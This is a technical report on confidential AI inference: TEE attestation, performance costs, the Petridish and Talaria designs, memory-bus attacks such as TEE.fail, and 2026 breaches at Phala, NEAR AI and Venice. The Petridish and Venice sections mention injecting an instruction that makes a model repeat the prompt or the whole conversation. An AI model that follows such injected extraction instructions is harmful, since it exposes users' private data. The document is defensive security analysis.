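The protection starts before the patient opens the app. As the virtual machine boots, it records each piece of software with a hash function H, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Finding a second program with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The hardware keeps a running value and updates it for each component:

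new value = H(old value, H(component))

Suppose the machine loads its firmware, then the operating system, then the inference program. Starting from zero, the running value takes three steps:

M₁ = H(0, H(firmware))

M₂ = H(M₁, H(operating system))

M₃ = H(M₂, H(inference program))

The last value, M₃, is the measurement. Changing a single character in any of the three components, or loading them in a different order, gives a different M₃. Software can add to the running value but can't set it to a chosen number. Each component is also recorded before it takes control. A malicious operating system could record a false fingerprint for the inference program it loads next, but its own fingerprint is already part of M₂.

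The TEE also generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and can give the public key to anyone. When the patient asks for a summary, the exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. The phone picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The TEE passes the nonce and its public key to the processor.
3. The processor writes a report containing the measurement, the debug setting and H(nonce, public key). It signs the report with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip's manufacturer.
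4. The phone checks the signature, recomputes H(nonce, public key) from its own nonce and the key it received, and compares the measurement with a published value. If any check fails, it sends nothing more.
5. The phone combines the TEE's public key with a new private key of its own to derive a shared secret. It encrypts the letter with that secret and sends the ciphertext along with its own public key.
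6. The TEE derives the same secret, decrypts the letter, runs the model and returns the encrypted summary.

Each check in step 4 blocks a different attack. If the report did not cover the public key, the provider could attach its own key to a genuine report, decrypt the letter and then pass it on to the TEE. Without the nonce, the provider could replay an old report from a machine whose private key had since leaked. If the phone did not check the measurement, it would accept a genuine Intel or AMD chip running a program written to steal letters.

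The GPU's identity must be verified too. Li and colleagues obtain a signed statement about the GPU from NVIDIA's attestation service and include the statement's hash in the processor's report. *OpenPcc* sends the evidence from both chips to Intel Trust Authority, an online verification service, which returns one signed token covering both.

*OpenPcc* departs from the simple exchange to save time. Its gateway stores Intel's token and gives it to many users until it expires after about five minutes, so the nonce comes from Intel's service rather than from each phone. A user gets proof only that the machine passed the checks within the last few minutes. The machine also keeps one private key for as long as it runs, so an attacker who extracted the key could decrypt any conversation recorded since the last restart. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe a Stanford prototype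 from 2025 that uses new keys for every session, which protects past conversations if a long-term key leaks.

The protection depends largely on how strict the client app's checks are. *OpenPcc*'s security analysis assumes that the measurements cover the firmware, the operating system and the application, but the paper's detailed list of processor-side checks includes only one software fingerprint, the firmware's. A client that checked nothing more would not notice a replaced inference program. The prototype also accepts processors that Intel's service reports as out of date, and it downloads Intel's signature-checking keys from an address given in the token. A client has to check that this address belongs to Intel, or a forger could supply both a false token and the keys that make it look valid.

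The company's weights can reach the TEE through a similar exchange. The provider stores the weights encrypted. The TEE sends its signed report to a key management service, which checks the report and returns the decryption key, encrypted so that only that TEE can open it. An app can also protect prompts with such a service, but anyone who can edit the service's access rules can let other software decrypt the prompts.

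Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the measured program be a general loader that works with many models. This lets the provider change models without changing the program. But because different models can run under the same measurement, the patient cannot tell from a valid report alone which model processed the letter. A designer could add a hash of the weights to the report, though no one could tell from the hash how the model behaves.

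### What a measurement proves

A measurement is a string of characters that means little by itself. The patient's app can compare it with a published string, but somebody has to know what the program it identifies does.

This requires source code that outsiders can read. If the provider keeps the code secret, Li and colleagues explain, attestation shows only that the machine is running the software the provider chose. That software could save every letter and still pass every check. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review that grades providers against a checklist, describes a case from May 2026, when the Phala models offered through a provider called RedPill started from development images that let the operator log in remotely. The measurement included the start-up script that set up the login, so the attestation was accurate even though the operator could log in. The review notes that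 no check by the user's software could close this gap.

Published source code is useful to users only if someone can check that it matches the running program. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, because their tools insert dates, file locations or other details. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the code and check that the result has the published measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging it for the TEE. Otherwise users have to trust whoever built it. They also have to trust the build tools, which are an attractive target for attackers. A talk at the 2016 Black Hat security conference showed that developers were downloading tools for SGX over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have altered them. Software that compares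 a compiled program with its source can partly make up for a build that isn't reproducible.

The third requirement is a public log of approved measurements that nobody can alter unnoticed. Without one, a provider could publish honest, reproducible code for everyone but give one patient's phone the measurement of a special version that copies letters, and the phone's checks would succeed. If phones accept only measurements from the log, the provider must also publish the special version's measurement there, where researchers can see it and ask for the code. The log deters such an attack only if somebody watches it. According to *Is private inference real yet?*, the provider NEAR AI records each change to its software's hash on a public blockchain, and a client program called Hermes then refuses to connect until a reviewer has approved the new hash.

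Even a complete chain from source code to log covers the software only as it was at start-up. An intruder who later exploits a bug in the running program does not change the measurement. Old versions cause a related problem, because a program with a known flaw still has a genuine measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired version, exploit the flaw and use the program's access to decryption keys. Providers therefore have to take care to withdraw approval from old versions.

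### Services in use

*OpenPcc* compares several designs on seven properties, including reproducible builds and whether the hardware manufacturer is independent of the service operator. It does not grade them on whether users can identify the weights. The table combines its findings with Cohere's documentation and news reports about OpenAI's test.

| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect | Are the weights identified? | Who must still be trusted |
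|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, in Apple's data centres | Apple's own servers and chips | Software images in a public log; part of the source code | Not graded by *OpenPcc* | Apple, as operator, hardware maker and issuer of the hardware's certificates |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's TPU accelerators | Neither the source code nor the compiled programs | Not graded by *OpenPcc* | AMD for the processor; Google for the accelerator and the software |
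| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs | Build process, policies and program images, according to Cohere; some firmware stays closed | Weights are not on Cohere's list of trusted components | The chip makers and Intel's attestation service |
| OpenAI Private Inference, in its November 2026 test | Confidential computing hardware; 凤凰网 names no maker | OpenAI promises verifiable controls | No details reported | OpenAI, until outsiders can check its controls |

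Apple publishes more than Google, since researchers can examine the software images that run on its servers. But they cannot rebuild those images, because Apple has not released all of the source code or the build process. *OpenPcc* also criticises both companies for acting as both operator and root of trust, the party whose signature certifies the hardware. An insider who could misuse Apple's signing keys might attest to an unprotected machine, and no outside company could contradict the attestation. *OpenPcc*'s own comparison chart nevertheless gives Google full marks for separation of trust. The inconsistency probably arises because AMD vouches for the main processor and Google for the TPU, both of which must be sound to protect the user.

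Apple's extension to Google Cloud would divide these roles further, because Apple would no longer control all of the hardware. Users would depend somewhat less on Apple, but they would also depend on the security of NVIDIA's chips and on Google to keep attackers from physically reaching those chips.

Cohere's service went live on 16 September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere registers the expected measurements with Intel's service, which checks each virtual machine against them as it starts. Cohere's documentation describes the program images as open source, while Kerner says Cohere plans to release the full serving software. Until that release is complete, customers can confirm that the measurement is the expected one but cannot fully confirm what the software does.

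Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens once at start-up or for every request. A Cohere director told Kerner that "every inference returns an attestation report". A report that arrived only with the answer would be too late to protect that prompt. According to Cohere's documentation, the customer's software checks the attestation before it sends any data, which is safer.

Less is known about OpenAI's service. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI first presented it on 29 September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), describes it as an alpha version with no published price and says it comes with automated safety checks that OpenAI staff can run without seeing the content. The announcement matters because OpenAI is one of the few companies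 with frontier models. For now, the evidence for the protection is OpenAI's own description of it.

### The effect on speed

The GPU multiplies numbers just as fast in confidential mode. The extra time comes from moving data and commands between the CPU and GPU, since each transfer must be encrypted. A small model computes quickly and spends a larger share of its time on transfers, so it slows down more than a large one.

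Biderman and colleagues measured the slowdown on an H100 with models of 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter model, requests per second fell by 22% on average across different batch sizes (the number of requests the GPU handles together). For the 32-billion-parameter model, they fell by 0.3%. At batch sizes typical of chat, from 4 to 16, the 3-billion-parameter model slowed by about 28.5% and the 8-billion-parameter model by about 4.6%. Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the slowdown is negligible from 10 billion parameters upwards, but they tested no models between 8 and 32 billion.

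Their prototype offered a weaker guarantee because it ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in a virtual machine whose code Microsoft does not publish. They acknowledge that users of the demonstration therefore had to trust Azure, although the design was meant to remove the need to trust such an operator. This does not affect the timings, which depend on the hardware and the encryption.

*OpenPcc* gives newer figures for Llama 3 8B on an Intel processor and one H100. Over 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size, the median delay before the first token rose by 6.73%, and the median speed of later tokens fell by 3.78%. The largest increase in the initial delay was 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt, where the model had very little work to do. Obtaining an attestation token took about two seconds, but many requests can share one, so the added time averages roughly 22 milliseconds per request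 over 100 requests.

The two studies disagree about large batches. Biderman and colleagues report that the slowdown grows considerably at batch sizes of 32 and above, whereas *OpenPcc* had some of its smallest relative delays at a batch size of 64. The studies used different processors, serving software and baselines, so their results don't establish how large batches affect the slowdown in general. The question matters for cost because a provider earns more from each GPU when it can process many requests together.

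These differences are small compared with the slowdown from computing on encrypted data. *OpenPcc* produced about 88 tokens per second for a single user, so a 100-token summary of the cardiology letter would take a little over a second, plus about two seconds if the phone needed a new attestation. *Cachemir*, the homomorphic system with a model of the same size, would need nearly three hours. Both hardware studies used a single GPU, so their figures do not show how much encrypted links between many GPUs would slow a frontier model.

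### Keeping the prompt from the model owner's software

A confidential virtual machine usually runs serving software from the company that owns the model, and that software reads every prompt. If the company publishes the software, users can check it. A company that wants to keep both its software and its weights secret needs a different arrangement.

The company could run a separate, isolated copy of the model for each user, but this wastes memory. Li and colleagues calculate that a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold only three copies. Their system, Petridish, lets users share one copy. It runs an open-source operating system in a confidential virtual machine over which no party has special control. Each user gets a private process, and the company's software runs in a separate service process that serves everyone. The operating system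 keeps the processes apart and prevents the private processes from sending the company's weights out over the network.

The patient's process reads the letter and computes a key and a value for each of its tokens. These are lists of numbers that the model consults whenever it writes a new token. In the attention step, the model scores each earlier token's key against a query from the newest token, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the values. Petridish splits this average into one part for the letter and one for the summary written so far:

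A = (γ_in × A_in + γ_out × A_out) / (γ_in + γ_out)

A_in is the weighted average over the letter's tokens, and γ_in is the sum of their weights before normalisation. A_out and γ_out are the same quantities for the summary. Suppose the letter has two tokens with weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20. Then γ_in is 4 and A_in is (10 + 60) / 4 = 17.5. If the summary has one token with weight 4 and value 30, the combined result is (4 × 17.5 + 4 × 30) / 8 = 23.75. Taking the weighted average of all three tokens at once gives the same number, so Petridish does not change the model's answer.

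The service process receives 17.5 and 4 from the patient's process but never sees the two tokens. Li and colleagues argue that such averages discard too much information for anyone to reconstruct the prompt. Their argument is plausible for ordinary queries, but it is not a proof like those for encrypted computation. A malicious service process could choose queries that give nearly all the weight to one token at a time, or it could insert into its generated text an instruction to repeat the prompt. Li and colleagues exclude such behaviour by assuming a semi-honest model owner, and suggest that the private process could watch for unusual attention patterns.

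Petridish also leaves the answer readable to the service process. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers recovered little of real prompts from the answers. That may reassure someone who asks for a poem, but hiding only the prompt protects very little when someone asks for a summary of the cardiology letter, because the summary contains the diagnosis and the change of medicine.

In tests on an H100, Petridish was about five times as fast as running separate copies of the model, but much slower than a shared service without this protection. Its processes exchange data at every layer, and the prototype sends that data through the CPU. Switching off the GPU's confidential mode cut the measured time to about a third, so most of the delay came from encrypting these transfers.

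Talaria, the system presented in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, also protects the answer. The confidential virtual machine handles the letter, the attention step and the choice of tokens. An ordinary GPU outside it stores the weights and does the large multiplications on disguised numbers.

To see how the disguise works, suppose the numbers (3, 4) represent a token and the secret weights are (2, 5), so the correct product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26. During set-up, the virtual machine sends the GPU a public list, (1, 2), and the GPU returns the list's product with the weights, 12. For each token, the virtual machine then picks a secret random number, say 7, and adds 7 × (1, 2) = (7, 14) to the token's numbers. The GPU receives (10, 18) and returns 10 × 2 + 18 × 5 = 110. The virtual machine subtracts 7 × 12 = 84 to get 26, without receiving the weights.

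In the same example, the GPU's owner knows that the mask is some multiple of (1, 2), so it can cancel the mask by doubling the first number and subtracting the second. The disguised numbers give 2 × 10 − 18 = 2, and the real ones give 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so the owner learns this combination exactly, whatever the random number was. Real systems use longer lists and many public lists at once, which leaves fewer combinations exposed. Talaria cannot use enough public lists to hide every combination, because the virtual machine could then work out the weights from the set-up products.

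The paper's appendix acknowledges this trade-off. Because of it, the masks that Talaria uses cannot strictly meet the paper's formal definition of privacy, which requires any two prompts of the same length to look alike to the provider. A provider could in principle compute the exposed combinations for every token in the vocabulary and look for a match, much as in the attack on shuffled data.

On a collection of patient notes, the strongest existing attack recovered 98.64% of the prompt's tokens without Talaria and 1.53% with it. Talaria did not change the model's answers. With up to 32 users, it was faster than both Petridish and separate copies of the model. It still takes longer than an unprotected service to begin an answer, because it cannot process several users' prompts together. For the cardiology letter, Talaria offers more than Petridish does, but a patient would be relying on the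 failure of known attacks and on the provider following the protocol.

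## How protection against the provider has failed

Pattern Labs and Anthropic sort the security risks of confidential inference by origin. Some are inherent in the components a provider buys, such as the processor, its firmware and the cryptography that protects its memory. Others come from how the provider designs, configures and runs its own system, and these can expose a prompt even if every component is sound. A provider can fix its own badly configured server the same day, but it can't redesign a chip and has to rely on the chip maker for updates it can install.

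### Repeated patterns in encrypted memory

The memory bus is the set of wires connecting a server's processor to its memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt data before it leaves the processor, so anyone who taps the bus should get only ciphertext. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from that ciphertext. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device called an interposer between the processor and the memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers built theirs from off-the-shelf electronics for under $1,000, and that it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

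The attack is possible because the memory encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends only on a key, the address in memory and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus twice. Encryption for network traffic prevents this by mixing in a number that never repeats. To do the same for memory, the processor would have to store and check a number for every small block, which would take space and time in a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

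Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no value at one address, and an observer records the ciphertexts 8F, 8F, 3A and 8F. The observer can't decrypt them but can see that the value changed and then changed back. If the program always starts from "no", the sequence must be no, no, yes, no. Secret keys can leak in a similar way. With a common type of digital signature, the signing program works through a secret random number piece by piece. Repeated ciphertexts can reveal those pieces, and anyone who learns the number can calculate the signing key from the finished signature.

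WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published a few weeks before TEE.fail, used interposers on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. An operator does not always need an interposer, because a hypervisor can copy ciphertext out of memory. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that used ciphertext patterns to extract a model's weights. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. It does not stop a device attached to the memory bus from doing so, and TEE.fail extracted keys from AMD machines that had the feature.

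### One stolen key, many machines

The owner of the server that handles the cardiology letter could use an interposer to extract the TEE's private key and decrypt the letter. In some cases, the researchers also extracted attestation keys, which the hardware uses to sign its reports, from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. An attestation key is more valuable because a thief can use it far from the machine it came from.

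The patient's phone accepts a report because it was signed with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. The signature proves that whoever made the report had the key, but not that the key is still inside a chip. Someone who steals the key can therefore use an ordinary, unprotected computer to sign a report that contains an approved measurement, the phone's fresh nonce and the thief's own public key. The report passes every check on the phone, which then encrypts the letter so that the thief can read it.

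Unless the phone checks for one particular chip, it will accept a key from any genuine chip of the right type. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a machine in a distant data centre without going there. The attacker would also have to divert the phone's traffic to the false machine. This would be difficult for a stranger, but the provider already carries that traffic, and so does an intruder who controls the provider's gateway.

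The researchers also used stolen keys to run AI work outside any TEE while passing the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing. They didn't have to extract a key from the GPU, because in a typical design the processor's report ties a particular GPU to a particular virtual machine. An attacker who can forge that report can attach a genuine statement from a GPU somewhere else.

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft. An interposer that only reads signals leaves no trace in the server's software.

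### When the attacker owns the building

AMD announced in its 2025 security bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel likewise said that TEE.fail did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Neither company had previously promised to protect against them. AMD's bulletin refers to an earlier technical paper that excluded physical attacks, and ANSSI had noted the same exclusion among hardware vendors.

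Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for many customers. An attacker has to open a server and fit a device next to its memory, in a building with guards and cameras, and a large cloud company that did this would risk its whole business if customers found out. A small provider that rents machines from such a company usually can't enter the building. TEEs can still protect the patient from that provider's staff, as long as the cloud company keeps its own staff and visitors away from the memory.

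Excluding physical attacks is much less reasonable if the provider owns the machines, because private inference is meant to keep the provider out, and an owner can attach anything it likes to its machines. An attack that uses a device made from ordinary parts for under $1,000 also seems closer to the simple physical attacks that the Confidential Computing Consortium aims to resist than to the invasive ones it excludes.

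Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on protecting model weights from the most capable attackers, which requires that a TEE include protections against physical attacks. A company following that standard would not rely on SEV-SNP alone to protect its most dangerous model, but it may offer the same technology to patients to protect their letters.

Phala, a company that runs models in TEEs, responded to the DDR5 attack by telling its users, "No action required." It also proposed Proof-of-Cloud, a scheme that would verify the rack holding the server as well as the TEE. If phones accepted only chips registered at known data centres, a thief could no longer use a key from a server bought for the attack. But the scheme can't show that a registered data centre's owner is honest, so users would still have to decide whether to trust the owner.

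### Flaws that a manufacturer can patch

An operator can exploit some inherent flaws with software alone. Unmitigated Risk describes CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, which is supposed to stop the operator from altering a virtual machine's memory. The Heckler and TDXdown attacks affected TDX in 2024. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode on a machine that used SEV-SNP, and no software above that level can be relied on to detect it.

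Manufacturers generally treat these flaws as their responsibility and issue updates. But a user can't rely on the server's operator to install them, because an operator who wanted to read prompts would have a reason to keep the vulnerable version. The user's app therefore has to check the server's version and refuse to connect if it is too old.

The version number also has to come from a reliable source. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how WhatsApp handles this after the audit. The app takes patch levels from data that AMD has signed, which compromised firmware on the server can't forge, and compares them with minimum values in its own source code. A server that has missed an important update fails the comparison, even if its operator claims it is up to date.

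### Prompts with bait in them

Most inference providers use no TEE, and until recently outsiders had little evidence of how well these companies protected prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that HD Moore's research team at the security company Dragos collected some between July and November 2026 by sending two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are false secrets used as bait.

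Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists the bait as AWS keys, hostnames, URLs and passwords that existed nowhere else. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that the keys belonged to an empty AWS account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to log in with one, so any login meant that someone had read the prompt and was trying to use its contents. Each prompt had its own bait, so the researchers could tell which one had leaked.

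Intruders had broken into at least three providers, the earliest in mid-July. According to Cornelißen, none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. Zero data retention (ZDR) does not protect against an intruder who is already inside. Resellers had also read prompts and passed them to companies that should never have received them, even when the request was flagged for ZDR.

The study probably undercounts the leaks, because a thief who reads a medical letter to learn a diagnosis has no password to try, and a careful thief would avoid suspicious keys. Some signals are also ambiguous. An automated link checker might visit a URL without anyone reading the prompt, so a login with a false AWS key is stronger evidence. When a prompt passes through several companies, the bait shows that somebody along the route leaked it, but finding out who may take further investigation.

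Many of the routes the test prompts could have taken ran through OpenRouter, an aggregator that forwards requests from a single interface to many providers. On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also removed 125 endpoints, each a provider's access point for a particular model, from its list of ZDR-eligible endpoints. Some of these removals were precautionary. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

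OpenRouter is now adapting the researchers' method for continuous testing and checking network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties. In its announcement, it links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together, and says that some affected providers have published nothing. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it dropped.

### Phala: a server outside its own protection

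Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference, was apparently one of the three. OpenRouter had been sending it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent nothing after 11 November. Miller points out that TEE-based providers together handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens, so they are overrepresented among the companies it dropped. Three companies are too few to tell whether such providers leak more often than others, but the case shows that a company can sell private inference and still leak prompts.

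The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which doesn't give traffic the TEE's full protection, so the TEE itself did not fail. The attacker also needed access to the surrounding systems and got it through Phala's monitoring dashboard. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had warned in 2025 of a related danger, that an attacker can watch a program run if its TEE allows debug mode.

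Phala, too, had received warnings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported that production traffic was passing through software left in development bypass mode. In May, *Is private inference real yet?* had reported that Phala's development images allowed its operators to log in remotely.

Phala also had a different deployment failure on 1 June, when an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud interface to change other customers' confidential virtual machines, according to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026). Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) says the attacker added a malicious script that ran before the customer's program and may have read decrypted environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys. Phala advised affected customers to replace the machines and the secrets.

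Both incidents began in administrative systems outside the TEE. A provider needs these systems to start, monitor and update its machines, and they are easy to overlook because they don't normally handle prompts. But anyone who can use them to choose what runs inside a TEE, or whether a server uses one, can bypass the hardware's protection without breaking it.

### NEAR AI: an open route inside the TEE

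An intruder got into NEAR AI's confidential service even though it ran inside TEEs. The provider serves its models with SGLang, an open-source program that reads prompts and runs the model. Administrators can send SGLang commands at addresses called control routes. One of these routes updates the model's weights and can run code contained in the data it receives. SGLang's designers meant an administrator password to protect this route, but according to Miller, NEAR AI's configuration never set one.

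Only a proxy that screened outside requests protected these routes from the internet, and the proxy also had a bug. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker sent a request through the proxy to a control route and ran malicious code inside the TEE.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that on 8 November the intruder could have observed the requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. If the patient's letter had been among them, the phone would have run its checks correctly and found nothing wrong, because the hardware was genuine and had started the approved software, and an attack on a running program does not change its measurement.

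The intruder also moved from that server to other systems. NEAR AI confirmed that the intruder stole account details, such as names and email addresses, for about 100 users of its discontinued Private Chat. The intruder also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside any TEE. Two customers' access keys had appeared in logs, and NEAR AI revoked them. The company found no sign that anyone had opened users' stored Private Chat conversations or the files they had uploaded.

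NEAR AI explains in its report that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine, but not from a flaw in the software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). The company fixed SGLang on all its servers and now scrutinizes the inference software and the services around the TEE as closely as the TEE itself.

A password would have blocked this route, but the case also supports the broader advice from Pattern Labs and Anthropic that providers remove every unnecessary port, program and dependency from a TEE, because each one is a possible way in. General-purpose inference software has features for many kinds of users, and a service that only answers prompts may need few of them. Removing the rest also leaves less code for outsiders to review.

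### Venice: the key to the answer

Venice is a chat service that offers end-to-end encrypted access to models running at NEAR AI and Phala. When the companies announced their partnership, Phala said that neither its node operators nor Venice could see users' data. A researcher known as KTibow has since found a flaw in Venice's encryption that makes this untrue of the models' answers.

The user's device encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it, and supplies a public key with which the TEE encrypts the answer. This key doesn't have to be secret, but the TEE needs a way to verify that it belongs to the user. Miller explains that in Venice's format, the key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, in a header that Venice's server rewrites every time.

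Someone in control of that server could therefore replace the patient's key with their own. The TEE would then encrypt the summary of the cardiology letter for them, and they could read the diagnosis, encrypt the summary again with the patient's real key and send it on. The patient would get the correct summary and notice nothing. KTibow adds that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat all previous content, so the answer would include the rest of the conversation.

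This shows that Venice's staff, or anyone who broke into its servers, could have read answers, but not that anyone did. Even so, the promise had already failed for users who chose the service because Venice was supposed to be unable to read their answers.

Designers can avoid the flaw by encrypting both the prompt and the answer with one secret that the phone and the TEE derive from each other's public keys. If someone replaces the phone's public key in transit, the TEE derives a different secret and can't decrypt the prompt, so the request fails. In Venice's format, by contrast, the TEE can decrypt the prompt no matter which key it receives for encrypting the answer.

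### Why public code was not enough

NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and configurations of its confidential service so that anyone can check what is running. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every image of NEAR AI's software since July, dozens in all. It noted in August that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy shielded them from outside requests. But by its own account, which Miller quotes, it missed that one of the routes could run code and that the proxy had a bug.

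Each weakness looked tolerable to anyone unaware of the others. An open control route seems harmless if the proxy in front of it works, and a proxy bug seems minor if nothing dangerous is behind the proxy. A reviewer would have had to consider the two together to see the danger, ideally by trying to break into a test copy of the whole service.

The usual method of volunteer auditors isn't designed to find such chains. They collect the attestation evidence and look for ways the operator could change which program runs, or what that program can access, without the attestation showing it. This is a good way to look for a dishonest provider, but NEAR AI's attestation was accurate, and the problem was in how the program it identified behaved.

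Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had examined the same code since March and missed the Venice flaw. The code inside the TEE encrypted the answer with the key it received, as its designers intended. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to ask where that key came from and who could change it on the way. Venice's public documentation described the header, so a reviewer could have connected it with the TEE's behaviour.

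Phala's case differed because outsiders had reported similar problems, yet traffic still reached a server in bypass mode. Public code helps only if the company acts on reviewers' reports. Outsiders also had little chance of examining the monitoring dashboard through which the attacker got in, since attestation covers the software inside a TEE, not the company's other systems.

Reviewers can still distinguish between providers. *Is private inference real yet?* gives the provider Tinfoil a higher grade than most, after an audit confirmed that the settings its operator controls don't affect the prompt's path. It gives a low grade to a service backed by Chutes, whose attestations contain too little information to verify the code.

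### What stricter checking would change

According to Miller, professional auditors have examined only one part of this software, dstack, which is the open-source foundation of NEAR AI's and Phala's services. The firm zkSecurity audited it in 2025. Most of the faults behind the November cases were elsewhere, in SGLang, the proxy, a server's mode and a message's format. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that offers a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report flaws) for its service. This applies better to the independent providers than to the largest companies, because Apple has offered rewards for flaws in Private Cloud Compute since 2024.

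A paid audit by Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's attestation reports at the time contained neither a timestamp nor a nonce from the user's app, so an attacker could have replayed an old report indefinitely. This would have made a limited compromise permanent, which matters because a single break-in is usually much easier than one that lasts.

Professional auditors can also examine systems that volunteers can't see, such as dashboards and internal networks, and return to test the fixes. But an audit covers one version of the software, and NEAR AI released dozens of images in a few months. A bug bounty can continue between audits. It might also have encouraged someone to investigate what an attacker could do with NEAR AI's open routes, if the provider had permitted such testing.

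Checks on the user's device would have helped in some of these cases but not in others:

| Failure | Assumption that failed | Could a stricter client have prevented it? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | No attacker can reach the memory | Partly, by accepting only chips registered at known sites | Memory encryption that never repeats; independent control of the building |
| Phala's bypass mode | The production server uses its TEE | Probably, by refusing any server without a valid production attestation | Separate test and production systems; prompt action on reports |
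| NEAR AI's control route | The approved software has no exploitable flaw | No; the attestation was valid | Fewer features inside the TEE; audits that attempt a break-in |
| Venice's answer key | Only the user can choose who reads the answer | Only if the TEE also required a key tied to the encrypted prompt | Review of the whole route, including intermediaries |
| WhatsApp's reusable reports | A valid report describes the machine as it is now | Yes, by requiring a fresh random value in the report | Short-lived keys |

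A client's attestation check protects only the connection it is made on. If a health app sends the letter to an aggregator over an ordinary connection, the aggregator can read it, and the patient's phone never receives an attestation from the machine that runs the model. The aggregator could check the attestation itself, but the patient would then have to trust the aggregator. To keep the letter from every intermediary, the phone has to encrypt it for the TEE before sending it.

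The user also has to trust whoever wrote the client. WhatsApp sets its minimum patch levels in an app that it distributes itself, and a later version could lower them. Open source code and independent apps make such a change easier to notice. It is harder to guard against when a service runs in a web browser, because the provider can send new code each time someone opens the page, and could send one user a version that skips the checks.

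## What message sizes, timing and account data reveal

Suppose the patient's phone has checked the server correctly and nobody in between can decrypt the traffic. An observer on the network can still see the phone contact a health app's server at 9:14, send about 2,000 bytes and receive an answer over the next few seconds. Encryption doesn't hide these details because the network needs an address to deliver each message, and every ciphertext has a length and an arrival time.

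The length is informative because the ciphers in common use add almost nothing to the text. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this as:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. In an ordinary service, the provider can read the letter and has no reason to study message lengths. Private inference turns the provider into one more outside observer, and it has the best view because it carries all the traffic.

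### An answer sent token by token

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Suppose the summary begins "You have a weak heart." and each packet carries 100 bytes of fixed overhead. The tokenizer attaches each space to the word that follows it:

| Token | You | have | a | weak | heart | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with any leading space | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
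| Packet size in bytes | 103 | 105 | 102 | 105 | 106 | 101 |
| Packet size after padding | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Anyone can learn the overhead by using the service, and subtracting it leaves lengths of 3, 5, 2, 5, 6 and 1. "You have a good heart." produces the same lengths, so the observer can't be certain of the text but can rule out most other sentences.

Padding every packet to 120 bytes hides the word lengths and raises the total from 622 bytes to 720. The observer still learns that the answer has six tokens and when each one left the server. To hide that too, the server would have to send packets at a constant rate and add dummy ones until the answer reached a standard length. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that constant-rate schemes for web traffic more than double bandwidth use, and that one strong defence increased delays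 by 78% on the anonymity network Tor. It recommends minimising leakage within a fixed budget instead of aiming for zero. The delay is harder to accept than the extra bandwidth, which matters less for text than for web pages because a 100-token summary in packets of 1,024 bytes comes to about 100 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

### From lengths to sentences

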